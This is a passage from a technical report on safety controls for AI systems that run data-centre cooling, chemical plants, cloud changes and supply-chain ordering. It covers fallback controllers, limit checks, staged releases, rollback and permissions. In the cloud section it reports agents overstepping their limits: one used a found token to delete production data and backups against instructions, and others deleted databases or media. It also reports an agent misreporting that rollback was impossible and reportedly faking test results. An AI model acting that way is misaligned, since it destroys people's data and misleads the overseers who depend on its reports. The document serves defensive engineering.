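6. If BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or finds no permissible combination, the rule-based controller that used to run the plant takes over. People can also switch BCOOLER off at any time.

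The second step can be exact because a program can compare a proposed setting with a number. The third is a forecast, and BCOOLER keeps a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ *u*

where μ is the average prediction of the ten networks, σ is how much they disagree, *u* is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. (For a lower limit, the signs are reversed.) Luo and colleagues set α to 1. If σ were an accurate measure of a normally distributed error, a combination right at the edge would still break the limit about 16% of the time. Raising α to 3 would cut this to about 1 in 740 but would also rule out many good settings.

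The networks can also agree on a wrong forecast. In early versions, the forecasts depended little on the settings they were meant to evaluate, because the old controller had rarely varied those settings and the training data showed little of their effect. The forecast makes bad choices less frequent but can't guarantee safety, which depends on the later steps.

### Whether the fallback can still recover

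This division of work follows the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the equipment, a simple and proven one stands by, and separate logic decides when to switch. This works only if the simple controller can still recover from the state the equipment is in when it takes over. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, includes the same condition and warns that a system's inertia can carry it into danger even after the backup has taken control.

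A server hall can overheat within minutes if its cooling fails. It warms at a rate equal to the heat that the cooling fails to remove, divided by the heat needed to warm the hall by one degree. Suppose the servers give off 1,000 kilowatts, or 60 megajoules a minute, and assume that the air, racks and building together absorb 30 megajoules per degree, although real halls differ widely. If all cooling stops, the hall warms by 2 °C a minute. Starting from 24 °C, it would reach a limit of 32 °C in four minutes, so a check every five minutes could miss the whole rise. The monitor that triggers the fallback therefore has to run continuously and on site.

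Suppose this monitor needs 30 seconds to confirm a fault, 10 seconds to hand over control and 60 seconds to bring the fans back to full speed. The condition for a safe takeover is

*T* + *r* × *s* ≤ *T*max

where *T* is the temperature when cooling stops, *r* is the fastest rate of warming, *s* is the time the takeover needs and *T*max is the limit. Here *r* × *s* is 2 °C a minute for 100 seconds, or 3.3 °C, so cooling must not fail when the hall is above 28.7 °C.

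| Temperature when cooling stops | Time until 32 °C | Time left after the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 240 seconds | 140 seconds |
| 26 °C | 180 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 28 °C | 120 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 30 °C | 60 seconds | None, 40 seconds too late |

A controller that saves energy by running the hall warmer leaves less time for the fallback to take over. Engineers should therefore derive the highest permitted set-point from the takeover time, not from the highest temperature the servers can stand. They can allow more time for takeover after milder mistakes. If a bad set-point leaves the plant removing 800 of the 1,000 kilowatts of heat, the hall warms by only 0.4 °C a minute, taking 20 minutes to go from 24 to 32 °C.

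The limits must also keep enough chillers running, because temperature alone does not show whether the fallback can recover. If the learned controller has switched off a chiller that the hall needs and that takes five minutes to restart, a complete loss of cooling would warm the hall by 10 °C in those five minutes. The fallback would then be too late even if the hall started at 24 °C. BCOOLER may not switch a chiller on and off more than once every two hours, to avoid excessive cycling. Applying the same rule to the fallback could prevent it from restarting the chiller.

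The fallback also needs spare capacity. If it can remove 1,200 kilowatts, it cools the hall by 0.4 °C a minute and takes about eight minutes to reverse a rise of 3.3 °C. On a very hot afternoon the same equipment might remove only 1,000 kilowatts, which would stop the warming but leave no margin for a second fault.

### Google's move from recommendations to direct control

From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, claimed that the system cut the cooling bill by 40%. Operators told the developers that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without manual work. In August 2018, Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres, according to MIT Technology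 Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards. For each one, the right-hand column gives a failure it can help with.

| Published safeguard | Failure it can help with |
|---|---|
| The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence | Settings unlike those in its training data |
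| The AI checks actions against operators' limits, and the local control system checks them again | A faulty command from the cloud |
| Continuous monitoring for broken limits | An action that passed both checks but turned out badly |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a broken limit | Delay while a person responds |
| Smooth transfer during the switch | A sudden change that upsets the equipment |
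| Conventional rules as a backup | Nothing left in control after the AI stops |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | Commands based on old readings |
| Human override at any time | A problem that no automatic check recognises |

The monitor and both limit checks may share a temperature sensor, so the eight layers of protection may not be independent. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the backup took over, the figure most useful to anyone copying the design.

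Google reported that electricity savings rose from 12% when direct AI control began to about 30% nine months later. It compared the electricity used per unit of cooling with performance before AI control, so other changes at the sites could account for part of the gain. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for more safety.

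*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it isn't predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as reinforcement learning similar to that used in Google's data centres. The distinction matters little for safety, since the limits and the fallback have to work with either kind of controller.

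### Live tests in two buildings

The BCOOLER tests are better evidence of savings because Luo and colleagues compared the controller with an alternative under similar conditions. For three months at each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Cooling used about 9% less energy under BCOOLER at a university campus and 13% less at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The teams had tuned the rule-based controller before the tests, which made it harder to beat.

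Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was already near full capacity and there was less to optimise. The tests ran during the change between warmer and cooler seasons, so they are weaker evidence for the hottest weeks, when there would be the least time to recover from a mistake.

Writing down the limits was difficult. Building managers could easily recognise a violation but had never had to list every possible one in a form a program could use. Some limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permissible action. Others were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too. BCOOLER kept within most of the 24 limits on measurements about as often as the rule-based controller did. The team relaxed several limits after finding that the rule-based controller took actions forbidden to BCOOLER. Such changes need careful review, since an optimiser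 will take any permitted action that saves energy, including combinations the rule-based controller never tried.

The team also found missing data, stuck sensors, and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits. A unit mismatch can disable a limit without any sign of trouble. If an upper limit of 45 is in degrees Fahrenheit (7 °C) and the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20 °C passes the check.

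The researchers tested whether a new model had learned the effects of its control settings by checking it against known physical relationships. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. A model's combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it. This is a good acceptance test because a model can predict total energy use well while ignoring the control settings. The team also got better results by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller.

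BCOOLER retrained every day, so no version could build up a long safety record. Evidence that the system is safe therefore has to come from the parts that stayed the same, mainly the limit checks and the fallback.

### Later data-centre systems

In 2021 Meta began piloting a learned controller that sets the flow of air into its data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water in one pilot region. Meta says temperatures never left their permitted range under the controller. It generally keeps its halls between 18 and 30 °C. The controller changes only one set-point, and the temperature and humidity limits stay fixed. In 2024 Meta said it was extending the method to its existing data centres and planned to use it in the design of new ones.

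Meta trains the controller in a physics-based simulator, which can include weather and server loads that have never occurred at the site. Trial and error on live equipment would be risky, and a miscalculation could cause a loss of power (Meta, 2022). Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that simulators of server rooms are hard to calibrate and still differ greatly from real rooms. They trained their controller on past operating data instead and let it set the fan speeds and water valves of cooling units in a large commercial data centre. The controller saved 14–21% of cooling energy and broke no safety or operating limit in 2,000 hours of tests.

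Those 2,000 hours show with 95% confidence only that the controller breaks a limit less than once in about 670 hours, or 28 days. The loosest SIL 1 target for continuous use would need 150 times as many clean hours, although it applies to dangerous failures, not to every broken limit. The controller's training also doesn't rule out overheating. For each temperature sensor, Zhan and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to

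ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

from the controller's reward. This term is 0.13 when the temperature is 2 °C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 when it is 2 °C above. Because the penalty rises gradually, a large enough energy saving could outweigh slight overheating. A separate hard limit is therefore necessary however well the controller has performed.

A simpler model may be enough. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* describes a controller that used a linear model of a server floor and learned to regulate a large commercial data centre in a few hours. Zhan and colleagues consider such methods too limited for the complex behaviour of large rooms. An operator can compare the simpler and more complex controllers at a particular site by running them on alternate days, the method Luo and colleagues used. If the savings are similar, the simpler model is preferable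 because engineers can examine it more easily.

### A chemical column under AI control

The best-known production example is a distillation column, which separates a mixture of liquids by their boiling points. The automation company Yokogawa and the chemical manufacturer JSR ran one under AI control in Japan from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) put the total at 840 hours. Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning algorithm, developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, had to maintain product quality and a suitable liquid level while using as much waste heat as possible (Control Global, *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days*, 2022).

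Before the test, staff adjusted valves by hand because, according to the companies, conventional automatic control could not manage them. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the AI as controlling the "manipulated variables", the quantities, such as valve openings, that a controller changes directly. The AI therefore had more direct authority than BCOOLER or Meta's system.

According to Yokogawa (2023), the plant's later owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023 after a field test of almost a year. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a trade publication, adds that the AI ran within the plant's existing control system and eliminated batches that failed specification. These results all come from the companies or trade reports about their project. Bailey's *Yokogawa and JSR demonstrate 35 days of autonomous plant operation* accordingly describes the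 35-day test as "said to be" a world first.

If no dangerous failure occurred in the 35 days, there is 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below one every 12 days. A full year without one would lower that limit to one every four months. Either result would be useful evidence of normal performance, but much too little to justify making the AI the only protection against an accident.

The column is also a harder case for Simplex than a cooling plant. If conventional control could not manage those valves, there was no proven automatic controller to take over, and the fallback would have to be an operator or a shutdown. An operator may need several minutes to understand the situation, so the alarm must come earlier than it would for an automatic fallback. Operators who rarely work the valves may also lose the skill, which is a good reason to have them run the column by hand regularly.

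### Independent trips and AI inside safety functions

A limit check and a fallback controller can prevent many incidents, but a plant that could injure people also needs a separate safety system. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires this system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a control fault does not compromise it. For a column under AI control, this could mean a pressure trip with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve. The AI should not be able to change the trip's settings over the network.

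The trip also has to put the plant in a safe state, and what counts as safe depends on the plant. Cutting off the heat can make a distillation column safe, but shutting down the cooling makes a server hall more dangerous. An over-temperature trip in a server hall should start all available cooling and, if the temperature keeps rising, switch off the servers. Operators have to weigh switching off the servers against the harm of an outage, for instance if the servers support a hospital.

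TR 5469 covers AI inside and outside safety functions. It provides information but sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on safety. At level A1, AI can make decisions automatically within a safety-relevant system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a trip has to act. At level D, the AI is separated from the safety function and its behaviour is controlled so that it has no effect on that function.

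The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods. No adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared, so a Class III model is unsuitable for any use from level A1 to level C, though it can be used at level D. The report expects deep-learning models to be in Class II or III more often than in Class I.

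A controller that runs a hall closer to the trip temperature will probably trigger the trip more often, which puts it at level C. At that level, the report allows only models that stop learning before use, so BCOOLER, which is retrained daily, would not qualify. To argue for level D, an operator would need separate limits that keep the hall so far from the trip temperature that the AI cannot affect the trip.

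The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to the BSI summary, the series covers both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, listed all three parts as still in progress in May. He is secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation but, giving his own views, says that AI in manufacturing must still meet the current functional-safety standards. He also warns that incidents involving AI may not be reproducible and that engineers may have to retrain a whole model because they can't patch one component. Tightening a limit is therefore often the better first repair after a near miss, since engineers can test the new limit the same day.

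### Problems that limits on measurements miss

BCOOLER's two-hour rule would not prevent excessive wear, because a chiller could still start up to 12 times a day. At that rate, a compressor that lasts for 20,000 starts would wear out in less than five years, compared with 27 years at two starts a day. A monthly limit on starts would prevent this. Such slow effects are difficult for a learned controller to handle. Luo and colleagues did not let BCOOLER decide the order in which chillers run, because balancing wear between them would have required predictions weeks ahead.

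Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's performance over months or years. A learned controller may compensate by running other machines harder, so the water stays at the right temperature while the plant's reserve capacity shrinks. Engineers can detect this by comparing the electricity used per unit of cooling at similar loads and in similar weather. They should also test the fallback at full load periodically, because it needs that reserve.

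Sensor faults are more dangerous because the controller and the limit check may both depend on the faulty reading. In the BCOOLER tests, one chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the shared sensor to exactly 45 °F. This saved energy and was correct if the shared sensor was accurate, but if that sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was too warm and the limit check could not detect it. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor could also raise the water to 2 °F above the limit, because the controller would keep using the 47 °F set-point until it adapted.

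A second sensor helps, and engineers can also check whether the readings agree with the physics. For example, if water flows through the hall's cooling units at 40 kilograms a second and warms by 6 °C, it carries away about 1,000 kilowatts, which matches the servers' heat. If a drifting sensor shows a rise of only 4 °C, about a third of that heat is unaccounted for. A faulty flow meter could also cause the mismatch, but either way the operator has reason to switch to the fallback and investigate.

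A plant can also make poor product while every measurement stays within its limits. In a distillation column, a change in the incoming mixture can make the product impure even though temperatures and liquid levels remain in range. Only a test of the product would reveal this. If the column makes two tonnes an hour and the laboratory takes a sample every eight hours, the column could produce 16 tonnes of unusable product before the next sample. In a bioreactor, a controller might hold glucose near the top of its permitted range for days, although engineers had shown good results only for runs that spent a few hours there. A limit on average glucose over the whole run would catch this.

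## Releasing and reversing agents' changes to cloud infrastructure

Engineers can define a safe range for a cooling set-point, but many software settings have no such range because a value that suits one service can break another. Teams that run cloud services therefore try to catch a bad change while only a few servers have it, then restore the old setting. For example, an agent might find that an online shop's pages load slowly because its 1,000 servers wait up to five seconds for a busy database. The agent might propose cutting this timeout to one second, which would speed up most pages but break any whose database query normally takes two seconds.

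### Permissions for one task

The agent needs permission, perhaps for an hour, to read the shop's measurements and change one setting in production, the live system that customers use. Engineers can grant this through an access token, a digital key that software presents with each request. If the token permits only those actions, any other request the agent makes will fail and the refusal will appear in a log. With a broader token, a mistaken request could succeed, and engineers might notice it only after it causes damage.

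PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, suffered such damage on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It looked for another token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database and its backups. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. The agent deleted the volume despite standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked.

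Railway, the cloud provider, later recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the missing controls were a narrow permission on the token and a delay before deletion. Railway held deletions made on its website for 48 hours but carried out those requested by software at once. It now delays both. Its newer connection for AI tools also issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk for an agent to find.

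Permissions were also at issue in an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon's coding tool Kiro caused the 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a system. The report said AWS's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and could make changes without review.

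Amazon replied that a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), not AI, caused the interruption. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

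Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same interruption. However, access rights determine only what Kiro could delete, not why it deleted a system, if the report is correct. Under either version of events, the missing controls were a tighter role and a second reviewer. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, but users can change this setting.

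Keeping systems apart limits damage even when an agent makes a mistake within its permissions. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested agents that changed computer networks through simpler or more advanced interfaces. The interface affected the agents' success rate and cost, but not how often they caused collateral damage. The separation between customers' networks limited the damage whichever interface the agents used. This was a pilot with 4 to 20 runs per condition, so the evidence is weak.

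### Dry run and policy check

In a dry run, the agent sends its change to the infrastructure's control software, which reports what the change would do without making it. This exposes malformed commands and wrong targets. If the agent means to change one timeout and the preview lists forty, its command is too broad. The agent may misread the preview, so separate software should compare it with the approved task. A dry run can't show how the servers will behave after the change, so the shop's one-second timeout passes because it is a valid setting.

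A policy check compares the proposed action with written rules. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a strict version in which an agent can propose only seven types of recovery action. A separate component checks each proposal's type, scope and conflicts with other actions. If it rejects a proposal, it reports the broken rule to the agent, which can try up to three times. The agent cannot express a dangerous command outside the seven types, but it can still apply a permitted action to the wrong service. Repeated rejections are a useful sign that the agent has misunderstood its task.

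If the policy allows timeouts between half a second and ten seconds, the shop's change also passes this check, and the problem can then show up only under live traffic.

### A canary release in numbers

In a canary release, the change goes first to a small group of servers. CrowdStrike did not take this step when it sent out its faulty rules. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests a second, spread evenly over its servers, and 1 in 1,000 normally fails. To detect a doubling of the failure rate, the team counts errors in the first 30,000 requests to the changed servers. It should expect about 30 if the change is harmless and about 60 if the rate has doubled, so it restores the old setting if the count reaches 45. With this rule, the team catches a doubling 98% of the time and rejects a harmless change 0.6% of the time. Detecting a smaller rise takes more requests, about 570,000 for an increase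 of one-fifth with similar reliability.

| Servers with the change | Requests per second they receive | Time to notice a doubling | Time to notice a rise of one-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 servers) | 100 | 5 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 10% (100 servers) | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 9.5 minutes |
| 100% (1,000 servers) | 10,000 | 3 seconds | 57 seconds |

The team could hold the change at 1% for five minutes and at 10% for ten, then release it everywhere and keep watching. If errors double, about 30 extra requests fail during the first stage. Sending the change to every server at once would reveal the problem in three seconds, but about 6,000 extra requests would fail if a person then took ten minutes to reverse it. If the change breaks every request, the rule stops it at the 1% stage in less than half a second.

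These figures assume that errors are independent. Real errors cluster, because one slow database can cause hundreds at once, so the team should compare the changed servers with unchanged ones over the same minutes and leave a wider margin. It should also test only one change at a time on each service, or it can't tell which change raised the error rate. At 15 minutes per test, that allows four changes an hour per service, however quickly the agent can propose them.

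A staged release could still miss the shop's faulty timeout. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is for a sales report that takes two seconds to prepare. The new timeout breaks every such report, but the first 30,000 requests have only a 26% chance of including one. After full release, 8,640 reports fail every day, but they raise the total number of errors by only 1%. The team can detect the fault by counting errors separately for each type of request, because ten minutes at the 10% stage should include about six sales reports, all of which will fail.

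Some faults take time to appear, however much traffic the servers handle. A five-minute test won't catch a change that makes servers slowly run out of memory and crash after eight hours. The team should wait long enough for the slowest fault it wants to catch to appear, and the wait should include a busy period if the change affects capacity.

The agent shouldn't run the canary release itself. It might choose servers with little traffic, restart the ones that show errors, or declare success too early, as agents often did in the Incident-Arena tests. Separate software can pick the servers at random and apply the stopping rule.

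### Health checks and automatic rollback

Health checks can count errors, test whether programs are running or test whether an alert has cleared, and each can miss a fault that another finds. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a service was running the wrong program. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The paper's system, a group of language-model agents that repairs cloud failures, continued the repair because it also tested requests. After it corrected the program, none of 120 requests failed.

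Health checks can also cause damage when software acts on them. In the October 2025 outage described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, new servers entered service before their network settings had arrived, so their health checks alternated between failing and passing. Software then automatically took working capacity out of service until engineers turned off the automation. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity such checks can remove. Automatic rollback needs a similar limit, because restarting all 1,000 of the shop's servers at once to restore a timeout setting would cause an outage.

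For the shop, rollback means that software saves the five-second timeout before the change and restores it if a check fails. The software should do this without asking the agent. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze on changes. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him rollback was impossible, but that he later found it worked. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* record, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results.

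Replit lacked a barrier between development and production. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved rollback and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. Rollback existed during the incident, but Lemkin got his information about it from the agent. A company should test rollback before an incident and keep instructions for it that don't depend on an agent being right.

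### A record of who or what acted

After the change, engineers need to know the old and new values, who requested and approved the change, which agent and model version made it, and the results of the checks. The infrastructure should write this record because an agent may omit or misdescribe an action. The PocketOS agent later generated a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane and the press called a confession. Investigators can use this list as a lead, but the reasons a language model gives for its actions may not reflect the real cause.

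Each agent also needs its own identity. Railway's software treated the deletion request like one from an ordinary deployment script because the token was valid. If an agent uses an engineer's login, its actions will be logged under the engineer's name. Investigators can spot a borrowed token when its use doesn't match its purpose, for example when a token created for web addresses is used to delete a database. But the data may be gone by then, so logging can't replace limits on permissions.

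### What makes an action reversible

An action is reversible if three conditions hold: someone has saved the earlier state, someone has tested the steps that restore it, and the action has not yet had any effect outside the system. The shop's timeout meets all three. Testing matters because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or too old. When PocketOS lost its database, the latest backup it could reach was three months old, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

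| Type of action | Examples | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Undone exactly | Changing a timeout or a routing rule | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Offset by a further action | Placing an order, making a payment | Cancellation fees, bank charges, lost time |
| Not undone | Deleting data together with its backups, giving a drug batch to patients | The lost data, or the harm from doses already given |

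For the drug batch, recall is the only remedy, and it can only prevent further doses.

An action can move from one row to another over time. An order is easy to undo while it waits in a queue, but needs a cancellation once the supplier has it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions lets customers restore exactly what they deleted. STRATUS similarly replaces some deletions with a move to backup storage. Delaying the outside effect is often the least demanding way to make an agent's mistakes tolerable, though it uses storage space and doesn't suit urgent actions.

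In two later cases, companies had neither a delay nor a complete backup. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. The developer had given it unrestricted permissions. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Both are press accounts, but in each case the first missing control seems to have been a limit on the agent's permissions.

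### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

An agent that repairs failures may need several attempts, and each failed attempt can make the next one harder. Chen and colleagues designed STRATUS to undo failed attempts before trying again. One of its agents detects failures, one diagnoses them, one makes repairs and one undoes them. Their rule, called transactional no-regression, uses a severity score:

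severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Each attempted repair then goes through three steps:

1. The system records the state before the first command.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. The system measures severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

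In one of the paper's examples, moving programs off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the change stays. In another, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. The paper proves that severity at the end of each attempt can't exceed its value when the system first detected the failure, because reading data changes nothing, a repair that stays leaves severity no higher than before, and an undone repair returns the system to where it started.

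The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during an attempt, so the shop's customers would still experience the rise from 15 to 30. It also covers only what the score measures. With equal weights, a repair that clears three alerts and breaks two service commitments counts as an improvement, and deleting old backups might not change the score.

The proof assumes that only one agent can change the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt has a limited number of commands. To satisfy the second assumption, STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its rules may not recognise every destructive command, and that application data and interactions with outside systems may need compensating actions instead of simple undo. Restoring a purchasing database, for example, won't recall an order that has already reached the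 supplier.

They tested the system on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench, using GPT-4o, now an old model. They also tested two reduced versions, one limited to a single attempt and one that retried without undoing its failed attempts.

| Version | AIOpsLab problems solved (of 13) | ITBench problems solved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
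| Retries with undo | 9 | 9 |

STRATUS solved 69% of the AIOpsLab problems, compared with 46% for the best competing agent. But STRATUS was slower, taking more than 13 minutes on average, while the competing agent took less than four.

Undo made a large difference on AIOpsLab but none on ITBench, where the eight problems that restarts can clear left little damage to undo. The evidence for undo therefore comes from the 13 AIOpsLab problems. Chen and colleagues tried five levels of randomness in the model's output on those problems, and success ranged from 33% to 69%. Their main result uses the best setting, so it may be somewhat high. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, finds that evidence for rollback and similar safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

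### Changes based on stale information

In a real cloud, several agents, engineers and automated programs change the same system at once, which violates the first assumption behind STRATUS. The AWS outage of October 2025 involved only ordinary automation, but agents could fail in the same way.

AWS used one program to plan the internet addresses for its database service, DynamoDB, and three independent copies of another program to apply the plans. Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, one copy passed this check but then ran unusually slowly, and a second copy applied a much newer plan in the meantime. The slow copy's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second copy then deleted old plans, including the one now in use, which removed every address for the service in the affected region.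 The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it manually.

Undoing a change doesn't necessarily undo its effects on systems that depended on it. AWS found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but other services took nearly 12 more hours to recover. The system that manages servers had such a large backlog that it stopped making progress, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation.

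The main missing control was a second check of each plan at the moment it was applied. Simple rules against deleting a plan in use and against publishing an empty address record would also have helped. A canary release, which tries a change on a small part of the system first, would have been difficult because AWS used a single address plan for the whole region. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans before switching the programs back on.

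A language-model agent can easily leave a long gap between reading a setting and changing it. Suppose it spends three minutes working out a repair, and others change the setting once an hour on average. The agent then has a 5% chance of acting on stale information, so if it made 100 such changes a day, this would happen about five times. The usual remedy is to give each setting a version number. The server accepts a change only if the version is still the one the agent read, and it checks and writes in a single step. Rollback needs the same protection. Suppose the agent cuts the shop's timeout from five seconds to one, and an engineer then sets it to three in an emergency. A rollback that restored five seconds without checking the version would erase the engineer's fix.

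Version numbers don't resolve conflicts between two agents' goals. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent trying to delete a virtual machine permanently and another trying to delete and recreate it. If the second agent deletes the machine before the other does, the other agent's deletion fails because the machine is missing. That agent keeps retrying and eventually deletes the replacement. Each command is valid, and neither agent can tell from the error messages that another is pursuing an incompatible goal.

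Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, software that sits between agents and the cloud provider. It keeps a shared record of resources, including who changed each one and why. Before it forwards a command, it checks the command against the current record and locks the affected resources. For example, while one agent creates a machine in a section of the network, another can't delete that section, but work elsewhere continues. CloudWeaver also reserves scarce capacity, so two agents can't both take the last free network address.

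CloudWeaver is still in development, and its designers have tested it on a set of typical operations for Microsoft's Azure cloud. It can coordinate only the commands that pass through it, so an agent with a token for the provider's own interface could bypass it, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the 48-hour delay. When two agents issue opposing commands about a machine, CloudWeaver can delay or refuse one of them, but someone still has to decide whether the machine should exist.

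## Letting agents order and allocate in supply chains

A bad order may go unnoticed for months, whereas a bad server change usually shows within minutes. Most single orders are small, and a planner can cancel one or offset it by ordering less next time. A long run of slightly wrong orders is more dangerous. Suppose a hospital's stock record counts expired packs as usable, so its ordering agent buys 5% too little every week, and each order looks normal. If the hospital keeps two weeks of spare stock, it runs out after 40 weeks, even though its record still shows plenty. Errors also pass between companies, because a supplier sees an order but not the reason for it.

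### How small changes in demand become large swings

Orders tend to vary more at each step away from the customer, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect. Take a medicine that patients buy at a steady 1,000 packs a week. Pharmacies order it from a wholesaler, which orders it from the manufacturer. All three follow the same reasonable rule. Each week they move their forecast halfway towards the latest demand they saw, and they aim to have two weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order. This gives

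order = latest demand + 2 × change in forecast

In week 1, patients buy 1,100 packs. The pharmacies' forecast rises by 50, so they order 1,100 + 100 = 1,200. The wholesaler sees demand rise by 200, raises its forecast by 100 and orders 1,400. In week 2, patients go back to buying 1,000.

| Week | Patients buy | Pharmacies order | Wholesaler orders | Manufacturer makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
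| 1 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 950 | 800 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 975 | 925 | 850 |

A 10% rise lasting one week makes the manufacturer increase output by 80% and then cut it to 60% below normal. If deliveries took longer and each firm aimed for three weeks of stock, the peak would be about 2,560 packs. If all three firms based their forecasts on patients' purchases, the peak would be 1,400 packs, which is still high because each firm adds to its own stock.

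Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, prove that under rules of this kind the variance of orders grows at each stage by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of stock the firm aims for and λ is how far the forecast moves towards the latest demand. With θ = 2 and λ = 0.5, Γ is about 4.3, so the standard deviation slightly more than doubles at each stage. The proof assumes that demand in one week is independent of demand in the next, and it allows negative orders.

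The same feedback amplifies an agent's own inconsistency. Suppose agents run all three firms, and each agent's stock target varies at random with a standard deviation of 50 packs. The manufacturer's output will then have a standard deviation of at least 350 packs, even if patients buy exactly 1,000 packs every week.

### Agents in the beer game

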